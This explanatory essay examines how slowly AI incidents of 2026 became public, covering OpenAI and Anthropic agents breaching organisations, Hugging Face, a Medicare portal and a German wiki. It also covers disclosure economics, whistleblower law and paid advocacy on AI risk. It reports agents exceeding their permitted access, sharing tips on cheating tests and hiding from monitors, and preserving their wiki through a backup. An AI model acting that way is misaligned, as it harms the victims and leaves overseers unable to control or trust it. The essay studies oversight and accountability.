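In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into or misused other people's computer systems. The table lists the events roughly in order, with how long each took to become public.

| Event | Company found out | Those affected learned of it from the company | Public learned of it | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations, from April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
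| OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki, from about May | Date not public, but weeks before September | No notice reported | Early September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| An OpenAI agent breaks into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 18 June US time | By 12 August | 10 September, Australian time | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, from 11 July | 20 July | 21 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face |
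| Six cases of misbehaviour by OpenAI's models, the oldest from October 2025 | Dates include 25 May, 9 July and 9 August | Not stated | 16 September | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents use US government websites in unintended ways | Date not public | Not stated | 25 September | OpenAI and the research laboratory Transluce, for different sites |

In three of the six rows, someone other than the company spoke first. The Hugging Face attack is the least incriminating of these, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led its staff to make the connection on 20 July, and they told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

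The most serious case of possible concealment involves a German wiki. AI agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a largely dormant site for programmers, and used it to swap tips on cheating in their tests and hiding from human monitors. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted the address of a backup. Researchers from a group called Nightingale discovered this in late August. They also saw that the activity had stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters had published the story.

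Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. This denial does not address whether managers outside the legal team applied pressure.

OpenAI also defended its decision not to disclose. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it says that it had already published examples of agents using the internet in unintended ways, that it saw the wiki as another instance, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. This defence has some merit, since nobody expects a company to announce every odd action by a model in training. But a reader of the earlier examples could not have guessed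 that agents had spent two months running a message board on a stranger's website.

Outsiders kept finding more incidents. Fortune (2026) reported edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built, and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a single task involving Iowa cancer statistics. OpenAI acknowledged several incidents only after others had made them public, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI "misalignment" incidents after Hugging Face breach*. This was partly true of the government websites as well. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had taken public information from Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau sites. Transluce separately found a crude, failed attack on a Department of Education site by agents that probably came from OpenAI, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*. Transluce also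 found activity on other federal and state sites but could not firmly link all of it to OpenAI.

### Late discovery and late disclosure

A company may disclose an incident late because poor monitoring kept it from finding out sooner, or because it knew and then chose to wait or handled the matter badly.

NDTV's *Anthropic AI Models Hacked 3 Organisations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that Anthropic's models broke into the first of the three organisations in April, and that neither the company nor the victims noticed. In June, Anthropic could therefore have honestly said that it knew of no breach. Staff started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic says that they identified all three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. The company thus took about three months or more to discover the first breach,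 and then six days to disclose the incidents publicly.

Anthropic also published the number of test runs it had reviewed, 141,006, which put the rate at about one incident in every 47,000. However, it disclosed the incidents after a rival had already received the worst of the publicity, and it might have found the decision harder if it had been first.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI was slow both to discover the breach and to report it. The agent had been asked to research medical spending and got into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on nearly 100 pages of government messages, reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. The team emailed the Australian agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. (A count of 84 days combines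 the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email.) Discovery took at most 54 of those days, and at least 29 passed between discovery and the email.

The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. OpenAI sent it within days of the Reuters story about the wiki. The timing could be a coincidence, or OpenAI may have hurried to report the incident because it thought others might find it.

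The Australian government then added its own delay, telling the public about the breach two weeks after learning of it. Staff took the portal offline on 15 September, and three days later the agency's security chief wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement to publish nothing without mutual consent. Officials had good reason for some secrecy while they were still checking their logs. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 23 September and said that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

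Information can also fail to pass between departments. In its account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the team's findings were. OpenAI discovered the problem either one day or about eight weeks before it told the public, depending on whose knowledge counts as the company's.

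Outside investigators could establish such dates only if they had access to the records. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study AI risks, to examine the attack. Nolan reports that the company limited their investigation to roughly the week of the breach and their time in its offices to a few days. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told her that such groups depend on the company's goodwill for future access. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI for a list of all incidents in which its agents had escaped containment. His letter cites an employee who had told TIME that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company.

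### What silence should tell a reader

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers from 1981, worked out when silence amounts to an admission. Suppose each AI company has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally common, and can publish it at no cost in a form that anyone can check. If every company stays silent, the public assumes an average score of 50, so companies with scores above 50 gain by publishing. Once they do, the silent ones average 25, so those above 25 publish too, then those above 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst company has no reason to publish, and the public is right to assume the worst about any company that stays silent.

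The argument fails for AI incidents for several reasons. Disclosure can bring lawsuits, bad headlines, and questions from senators. If publishing harms a company as much as losing 10 points would, it will publish only when its score minus 10 is higher than the average score of the silent companies. Every company below 20 then stays silent. If the harm is equivalent to 30 points, every company below 60 stays silent.

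The company may also not know its own score, just as Anthropic did not know about its breaches. The economist Ronald Dye studied this case in 1985. If a quarter of companies have no information and the rest can publish for free, informed companies with scores below 33 can stay silent, because the public can't tell them from the uninformed ones. The public's best estimate for any silent company is then 33.

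Outsiders may be able to confirm that an incident a company disclosed really happened, but they can't easily check whether the company disclosed every incident. OpenAI said the six cases it disclosed on 16 September were neither a full account nor a measure of how often its models misbehave.

Finally, unravelling works only if the audience draws the right conclusion from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory. One participant, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a second participant, the receiver, or stay silent, but could not lie. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. In theory, senders should reveal every number above 1, and receivers should take silence to mean 1.

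In the experiment, senders revealed high numbers but often withheld low ones, and receivers overestimated the withheld numbers. Senders mostly expected this mistake, so they had good reason to stay silent. Receivers became more sceptical when the experimenters repeatedly told them what the hidden number had been. People who read about AI rarely get that kind of feedback, although they got some in the autumn of 2026.

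Suppose a company finds half of its serious incidents within three months and discloses half of those it finds. The chance of hearing nothing in that time is 75% if a serious incident has happened and 100% if none has, a likelihood ratio of 0.75. After three quiet months, a reader who thought an incident as likely as not should therefore lower her estimate only to 43%. Silence from such a company is slightly good news, contrary to the unravelling result, but it is much weaker reassurance than it feels.

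A refusal to answer a direct question should count for more, because a company with nothing to report could say so. Representative Pat Ryan wrote that after the Hugging Face attack, he and a colleague asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer. Even a refusal is not an admission, because lawyers often advise against answering such questions whatever the facts.

### Estimating the incidents that are not yet public

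If incidents take months to become public, any count of recent ones is too low. Insurers have the same problem with accidents that nobody has claimed for yet. They use the usual delay between accident and claim to estimate how many claims are still to come.

Suppose incidents happen evenly over a period of *T* days and the delay before each becomes public follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *m* days. This means that an incident that is still secret has the same chance of coming out tomorrow, however old it is. By the end of the period, the share that is public is

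share public = 1 − (*m* / *T*) × (1 − e^(−*T*/*m*))

With a period of 180 days and a mean delay of 90 days, the estimated share of incidents already public is 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.135), or about 57%. If the public knows of five incidents, the estimated total is 5 / 0.57, or about nine, so roughly four are not yet public.

| Mean delay | Share public after 180 days | Estimated total if five are known |
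|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 83% | 6 |
| 60 days | 68% | 7 |
| 90 days | 57% | 9 |
| 180 days | 37% | 14 |

Chance adds more uncertainty. With a mean disclosure delay of 90 days and five known incidents, the true total could easily be six or 13. The newest incidents are the most likely to be missing. An incident from 180 days ago has an 86% chance of being public, compared with 28% for one from 30 days ago, so the latest month will seem to have fewer incidents even if nothing has improved.

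A mean disclosure delay of 90 days is roughly right for 2026. The Medicare breach took 97 days to become public, the first of Anthropic's incidents took between three and four months, and the Hugging Face attack took five days. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates for OpenAI's six cases that imply waits of 38, 69 and 114 days between discovery and disclosure alone.

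But observed delays skew short, because incidents with long delays are still secret. In the example with a true mean of 90 days, the incidents public by day 180 took only 43 days on average to come out. A reader who put 43 days into the formula would estimate between six and seven incidents in total instead of nine.

The assumption that incidents come out one at a time is also doubtful. After July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic searched their old records, and outsiders began looking for traces of incidents, so many surfaced together. If agents are becoming more common, more incidents are recent than the assumed even spread implies, so the estimate is too low.

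The formula's biggest limitation is that it covers only incidents that eventually become public. If a third of all incidents never come out, the nine are the other two thirds, and the true total is about 13. The published dates would not show this, because an incident that is never disclosed has no delay to record. A second, independent list could show it, as with the incident databases. A regulator would check how many of the incidents outsiders had found were on the company's internal list, and how many of those the company had planned to disclose. Even then, incidents that left no trace outside the company would be underrepresented.

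### The law on whistleblowers and incident reports

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven choices that shape a reporting system, including who must report and to whom, whether near misses count, whether reporting is compulsory, and whether people can report anonymously. Existing laws differ widely on these choices, and most would have done little to get the incidents of 2026 reported.

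California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The deadlines start when companies "discover" an incident, but the law doesn't define that term, and the article advises companies to define it themselves. A company that searches its records slowly may therefore meet every deadline. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover events like the wiki takeover.

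The California act forbids retaliation against "covered employees" who report serious dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon worked on training models, so he might not have qualified.

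From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents promptly. The state's attorney general has already opened a confidential portal for people who work at AI companies, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push*.

European law goes further on both points. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Nolan gives the deadlines as 15 days, or two days for the most severe cases. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when. OpenAI may therefore have filed a report because the law required it, when members of Congress could not get one by asking. The European public still learned no more from the report than the American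 public did.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower protection has also covered breaches of the AI Act. The German article *Whistleblower & KI-Sicherheit* explains that the protection extends to former employees, job applicants and contractors, and that an employer who dismisses a whistleblower has to prove that the report was not the reason. Such a rule would help someone in the position of the executive OpenAI fired in January. Independent researchers without a contract with the company don't automatically get this protection, and groups like Nightingale would probably fall outside it.

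OpenAI has added a voluntary system for disclosing safety incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Any employee can flag a suspected incident. The company promises to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. More complex cases can take longer, especially when they involve other organisations. The Medicare breach and the Hugging Face attack both involved other organisations, so the fixed deadlines may not apply to the incidents the public would most want to hear about.

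Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill, in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. The last category would partly close the gap that the "Right to Warn" signatories described, because the danger would not have to be illegal. The bill would not require companies to report anything themselves.

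## Paid advocates on both sides of the AI risk debate

A company that keeps an incident quiet makes AI look safer than it is, and people who are paid to warn about AI could make it look more dangerous than it is. The forecaster Nuño Sempere has argued that more paid effort goes into finding arguments for AI doom than against it. Rob Bensinger, who has worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that every widespread claim has gone through some selection, and that people can check the arguments directly.

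Sempere argues that the number of arguments on each side should be judged against the work spent looking for them. Suppose that campaigners spend 100 years of paid work looking for arguments that AI will be catastrophic and find 12 good ones, while sceptics spend ten years and find three. A reader would see four times as many arguments from the campaigners, but the sceptics found 0.3 per year of work and the campaigners only 0.12, so with more paid work the sceptics might well find as many. This comparison somewhat favours the sceptics, because the first arguments anyone finds are probably the easiest to find. It also depends on who counts as a paid sceptic. Few people are paid specifically to argue that AI won't kill everyone, but AI companies employ many who would gain from a good argument that it won't.

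Bensinger's reply works best for arguments that are easy to check, such as mathematical proofs, whose validity doesn't depend on who paid the mathematician. Suppose a reader never rejects a sound argument and spots the flaw in nine out of ten unsound ones. If only one person has argued for a claim, and she finds no flaw in the argument, the likelihood ratio is 10. If advocates have written 20 unsound arguments for a false claim, she has an 88% chance of missing the flaw in at least one, so finding an argument she can't fault has a likelihood ratio of only 1.14. If she spotted 999 out of 1,000 flaws, that chance would fall to 2% and the ratio would rise to about 50.

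The case for catastrophe includes some arguments that a reader can check and others that depend on judgment. Anyone with the published code can rerun Anthropic's blackmail test, but whether a system much cleverer than people would keep pursuing the wrong goal is a matter of judgment, and a reader may miss a flaw in the reasoning. She can also check only the arguments she has seen, and an advocate can mislead her by leaving out the rest, as Yudkowsky's clever arguer did while saying only true things about the box.

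### Why people who have heard every argument tend to agree

People who believe an unusual claim often ask whether its critics have engaged with the arguments. Noosphere89 (2025), in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, quotes the economist Philip Trammell on why this question can mislead. In his account, someone hears a first round of arguments and judges how compelling they are, with some random error. She continues only if she is interested enough, in which case she states her remaining objections and hears a second round in reply, and so on. As a result, only people who liked the earlier arguments hear the later ones.

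Suppose 1,000 people start, the case has five arguments, and each argument persuades a listener with probability 0.7 whether or not the claim is true.

| Argument | People who hear it | Persuaded | Drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 490 | 210 |
| 3 | 490 | 343 | 147 |
| 4 | 343 | 240 | 103 |
| 5 | 240 | 168 | 72 |

The 168 people who accept all five arguments believe the claim, and they are the ones who go on to conferences and forums about it. A visitor there will find the best-informed people unanimous. Even counting the 72 who heard the last argument and rejected it, 70% of those who know all five arguments believe the claim, compared with 17% of those who started. Trammell points out that most people chosen at random would remain unpersuaded even if they had to hear all the arguments.

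He also explains why believers feel so secure. Each of the 832 doubters stopped at an argument that 70% of the people who heard it accepted. So every doubter seems to have an odd objection that most informed people reject, even though five out of six people who started on the arguments have some objection.

It would be more informative to know how many people started hearing the case for AI risk than to know that those who finished agree. Suppose 1,000 people start a case made up of five arguments, and only those persuaded by each argument go on to the next. If each argument persuades 70% of its listeners when the claim is true and 60% when it is false, about 168 people accept the whole case if the claim is true and 78 if it is false. Either way, the people who remain all agree with one another. Organisations that run courses on AI risk could record how many people enrol, when each one leaves,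 and what the leavers think. A better test would be to pay a random sample of people to hear the full case from both sides.

In a comment on the post, the user Raemon argues for direct checking, much as Bensinger does. He was slow to accept the case for AI risk because he could imagine clever people persuading him of something false. Reading the critics persuaded him over about four years, because they didn't seem to understand or address the main points. Noosphere89 accepts that bad replies are some evidence for a claim, but thinks selection effects are so hard to remove that arguments can provide only limited evidence.

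Raemon's experience is what one would expect if the case is sound, but it is also roughly what Trammell's model predicts for anyone who has accepted every step, since each critic will then seem to have got something easy wrong. His impression would be stronger evidence if undecided readers of the same exchanges also thought the critics had missed the point. Raemon adds that some more recent critics have engaged with most of the real points, though they have not changed his mind that the risk is extreme.

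Another writer, 1a3orn, thinks a movement can benefit from being off-putting. Email fraudsters who say they are from Nigeria lose sceptical readers at once and keep the credulous ones. Similarly, a movement with some implausible beliefs or an abrasive leader loses potential critics before they reach its central claims, so those claims seem to have few refutations. 1a3orn says this can happen regardless of what the members intend.

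The same selection effect occurs among sceptics of AI doom. Someone who finds the first few sceptical essays weak will stop reading sceptics, so people who have read all the sceptical literature will also tend to agree with one another.

### Fellowships and sponsored videos

The money that journalists documented in 2026 went mainly to spreading arguments rather than finding them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post report from April, describes the end of the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley. The programme supported about a dozen experienced video makers on condition that 60% of what they posted in those weeks dealt with AI's effects on society. Workplace automation counted as well as catastrophe, so the rule did not require posts about catastrophe.

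ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, also pays established creators. The 2025 and 2026 videos on its own YouTube channel had received just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, has funded 30 media projects on AI safety and says it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

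Those payments buy an audience for a subject, and the presenter does not have to agree with the sponsor. Hank Green, who made the SciShow episode, said he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", and he has also interviewed critics of AI hype without sponsorship. But a viewer who sees AI risk covered on three favourite channels in one month may assume each channel independently decided the subject matters, when one organisation may have paid for all three.

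Creators also choose the most frightening version of the material. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, said that his video on Anthropic's blackmail experiment did badly at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the company's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. One example can't show that the word caused the increase, but he chose it for its effect on the audience.

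In July, nearly 60 creators spent a month at the same Berkeley venue for a bootcamp that MIRI partly funded. According to Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, they lived there rent-free and had to post a video every day, on any subject. The organisers tried hard to avoid telling them what to say, and one said he would encourage creators to argue against taking extinction risk seriously if that was their view. The reporter watched hundreds of the videos and saw none that argued this.

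Selection probably explains some of that silence, which did not require anyone to forbid a dissenting video. The application form included an obscene question, partly so that people who would dislike the company could rule themselves out, much as 1a3orn describes. Most fellows the reporter spoke to had applied because of one of the organisers. They then spent a month among people who worry about extinction, and the other organiser acknowledged that fellows would have some incentive to agree with hosts they admired.

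Still, not all of the bootcamp's videos warned of AI catastrophe. One of its biggest successes, with more than six million views, corrected exaggerated claims about how much water data centres use, and the most viewed video was a joke about friendship.

Donors concerned about AI risk also support reporters through the Tarbell Center, which runs a fellowship that trains journalists and pays for them to work in newsrooms. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics of the 2025 fellows, as one would expect from a fellowship about AI. Measuring the effect of the money would require comparing the fellows' articles with those of other AI reporters at the same outlets, or with what the fellows wrote before the fellowship.

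Two outlets that reported on this spending disclose their own ties in their articles. Tarbell publishes Transformer, and the Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of doom campaigns, reports that the Future of Life Institute gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000 for policy work and more consistent messaging about AI risk. Tristan Harris, who helped make the "half of AI researchers" line famous, runs the center. Viewers of his talks would want to know about the grant, but it doesn't affect whether he quoted the survey correctly. The same goes for the communications firm that reportedly sought interviews for Coxon.

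### The industry's influencers and the 2026 elections

The best-funded opponents of AI regulation launched their campaign in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were backing a $100 million network of super PACs called Leading the Future. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network's stated aim was to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI.

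Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, also used influencers. According to The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a WIRED investigation by Taylor Lorenz found that the group had worked through intermediaries to cultivate left-leaning creators. In the same press release, The Tech Oversight Project accuses the group of running undisclosed advertisements on TikTok and Instagram. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies, and in its headline it attributes money from Brockman to OpenAI. If the advertisements were undisclosed, however, viewers could not ask who paid for them and discount them accordingly, as they could with a labelled sponsorship.

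Ordinary product marketing also produces favourable claims. Aftermath relays a CNBC report that Microsoft and Google have paid creators between $400,000 and $600,000 for partnerships lasting several months. The figures come from one unnamed person, but if they are right, a single deal costs as much as the Future of Life Institute's media programme plans to spend in four to six months. Andreessen Horowitz also ran an eight-week content creation bootcamp in San Francisco. A couple of weeks after it ended, the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen dismissed the Berkeley bootcamp's circle as a "lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money".

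In electoral politics, supporters of stricter rules spent at least as much as the industry's network. Their main organisation, Public First, started a few months after Leading the Future to counter it. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit, on condition that none of it was spent on elections.

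The table combines figures from two articles. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* summarises CNBC's count of election filings up to 20 October, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* provides the totals.

| What the money went on | Groups for stricter rules | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Primaries for Congress | $32.1 million | About $26 million |
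| Of which, one New York primary | About $15 million | $8.3 million |
| General election for Congress, to 20 October | $6.9 million | About $8 million |
| The whole campaign, as reported after the election | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |

The $63 million is Public First's own figure and covers only that group. Sledge counted $50.7 million for the two networks together in the primaries, about $7 million less than CNBC did, so the totals depend on which committees one includes. A large share of either total was spent on one primary. Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, lost it 35% to 39%, although his supporters outspent his opponents by nearly two to one.

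These sums are a poor measure of how many claims about extinction reached voters, because campaign money buys support for candidates, and an advertisement for a candidate need not mention AI. NDTV Profit describes both networks as enthusiastic promoters of AI, funded mostly by the technology industry. They disagree about regulation, but neither wants to stop the technology.

The networks' results also contain a selection effect. Voters elected 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates for Congress and 10 of Public First's 17. Many of the candidates on the industry's side ran in safe seats and would have won anyway, which makes its record less impressive. Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

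David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, has blamed the public's dislike of AI on what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Two thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll did say that AI will do society more harm than good. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its possible concerns about AI, behind jobs and human relationships. This result, which is presumably not the one the foundation wanted, suggests that anger about AI has spread mostly for reasons other than fear of extinction, and that paid warnings about extinction have so far had a limited effect.

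### Do warnings of extinction sell AI?

Some critics think that the warnings are themselves promotion. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, communication professor Serazio (2026) argues that AI companies with enormous valuations have to convince investors that they own the most powerful technology in history. On this view, saying that the technology could end civilisation makes it sound that powerful, and implies that it can also handle routine work such as answering emails. Serazio thinks a warning can be both true and good advertising, and he doesn't claim that the danger is invented. He considers Coxon's and Amodei's warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

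Those last words make this a claim about the effect of warnings, not the motives behind them. Coxon's loss of his unvested shares is good evidence that he wasn't trying to enrich Anthropic, but his post could still have made Anthropic's products look impressive. Researchers could test the effect by showing some people a warning about extinction and others a neutral text, then asking what they would pay for the product or the shares. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi come closest, but they measured how dangerous people thought AI was, not what they would pay.

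The companies' own advertising suggests that fear does not sell AI to customers. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. If a company believed that warnings of extinction sold subscriptions, its commercials would presumably hint at the danger. The argument that fear sells is more plausible for investors, who may pay for a small chance of owning something that transforms the economy.

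Powerful people in the industry also treat the warnings as a liability. Sacks says they have soured consumers on AI. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers" when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Brockman had already given $25 million to a network whose allies also call people who warn of catastrophe "doomers". That donation would be odd if talk of extinction reliably helped sales. Opposing the safety movement also caused problems for Brockman, who later withdrew a second planned donation of $25 million after OpenAI staff protested.

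The charge can still be true of some companies and some warnings. Pro-industry super PACs say that the regulation that safety advocates want would favour Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution. Amodei's motive for giving $1 million is therefore unclear, since he might have feared the technology or wanted to burden his rivals. An appeal for rules that would hurt his own company more than others would be easier to interpret.

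A general warning about what AI might do one day does a company little harm and may flatter it. But Evan Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence that was clearly on track gave investors a reason to hesitate, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked his own equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The theory that warnings are marketing explains these cases badly. Kokotajlo himself denies that safety advocates issue warnings to help the labs, but he sees a real risk that many are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. If so, commercial influence would affect which remedies advocates leave out more than it affects their warnings.

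A commercial motive weakens a warning without turning it into evidence of safety. Suppose an executive would warn with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.7 if it isn't, because warnings impress investors. His warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.14, so it should make a reader only slightly more worried.

In February 2026, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, published an essay on X warning that AI would soon take over most work done on a screen. It had 33 million views when Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* described the reaction, far more than Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter, posted the same month. Critics called the essay a disguised advertisement, and the journalist Tim Rice mocked Shumer, who sells AI tools, for telling people that their only way out was to buy such tools.

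One clue to who profits from a warning is what its author wants the audience to do. If Rice read Shumer's essay correctly, the readers it frightens become customers. Coxon asked his readers to support slower development or a temporary ban, which wouldn't sell subscriptions. But an author who profits from a warning can still be right, so what Shumer sells doesn't settle whether AI will replace office workers.

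### When opposing advocates reveal the truth

Courts rely on the idea that two biased sides can bring out the truth between them. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines mathematically when this works. It assumes that the parties can withhold information but cannot lie, because whatever they provide can be verified.

If the person deciding understands the subject, knows what each party wants and reasons well about their motives, competition may be unnecessary, because she can see through a single advocate's silence. If she lacks that knowledge or skill, adding a competitor is not generally enough. The exception most relevant here is when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Competition can then reduce her need for knowledge and sophistication, or even remove it. (It can also do so when she is trying to serve the parties' own interests,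 as a mediator might.)

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) restates the condition for complete disclosure as a requirement that, for every possible truth, somebody wants it known. Suppose the true risk from AI is 30 on a scale from 0 to 100, and both campaigners and the industry can prove it. Campaigners want the public's estimate to be high, and the industry wants it to be low. The campaigners will publish their proof if the public believes 20, and the industry will publish its proof if the public believes 50. The only estimate that neither side gains by correcting is 30. This is true even if the public has never thought about anyone's motives.

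The debate about AI partly meets this condition. On regulation, the two sides have opposed interests and comparable money. But no one can prove that the risk of extinction is any particular number, so each side can only offer forecasts and arguments that the other can't conclusively refute. The result applies much better to facts that someone can check, such as whether an agent broke into a website or how many people answered a survey.

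Campaigners also lack access to much of that evidence, because outsiders mostly don't have a company's logs. Gentzkow and Kamenica use an invented example to show why competition between companies may not help. Two firms each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well. Each firm can reveal which patients its own drug helps, or reveal nothing.

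| | Firm B stays silent | Firm B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A stays silent | A sells to 25%, B to 25% | A sells to 40%, B to 20% |
| Firm A reveals | A sells to 20%, B to 40% | A sells to 34%, B to 34% |

Each firm sells more by staying silent about its drug, whatever its rival does. Both therefore stay silent, although both would sell more if both revealed information about their drugs. A firm that reveals this information loses the patients its drug doesn't suit, who go to the rival even though they know nothing about its drug. An AI company that publishes its own incidents may similarly lose customers to one that doesn't.

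The outcome changes if each firm can test the other's drug, because each would gladly expose its rival's failures. Anthropic did something like this when it ran its blackmail test on models from several developers. Companies and independent researchers can test any model on sale, but they can't inspect another company's unreleased models or search its logs. The theory therefore predicts more openness about how released models behave in tests than about what happens during training, which fits the late disclosures of 2026.

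Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) found in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* that when disclosure is expensive, each party may disclose less because it expects the others to disclose, so adding more parties can leave the audience worse off. When hiding information is expensive instead, under some conditions each party reveals more because the others do. This is an argument for penalising companies that conceal incidents, as well as asking them to volunteer information.

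Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that the audience takes in every message without effort, so no advocate can drown out another. Real audiences see what their feeds show them. ControlAI's experience suggests that money can raise a message's reach 200-fold whether or not the message is true, and industry groups can buy reach in the same way. Enke's experiment showed that people often neglect what a source has left out, even after learning the rule it uses to select information, so competition between advocates helps such people only if they see both sides.

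Some views about AI that may be true have no rich sponsor. If AI were going to turn out much less capable than either camp expects, the companies that sell it wouldn't want that known, and neither would organisations that raise money to prevent a superintelligent machine from killing everyone. Gary Marcus argues for a version of this view, but neither election network had a reason to spend money on it. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, complains that the money flowing to both camps has polarised the field at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. A reader who takes the midpoint between the camps will miss any possibility that neither camp discusses.

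Paid opposition nevertheless has one advantage over neutrality, which is that each advocate has a reason to keep looking for evidence. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite work by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, who found that hiring two advocates with opposed interests can be better than hiring one unbiased investigator when information is costly to gather. If Sempere is right about the imbalance, a funder could correct it by paying capable people to look for the best arguments against catastrophe, and publishing what they found even if they failed.

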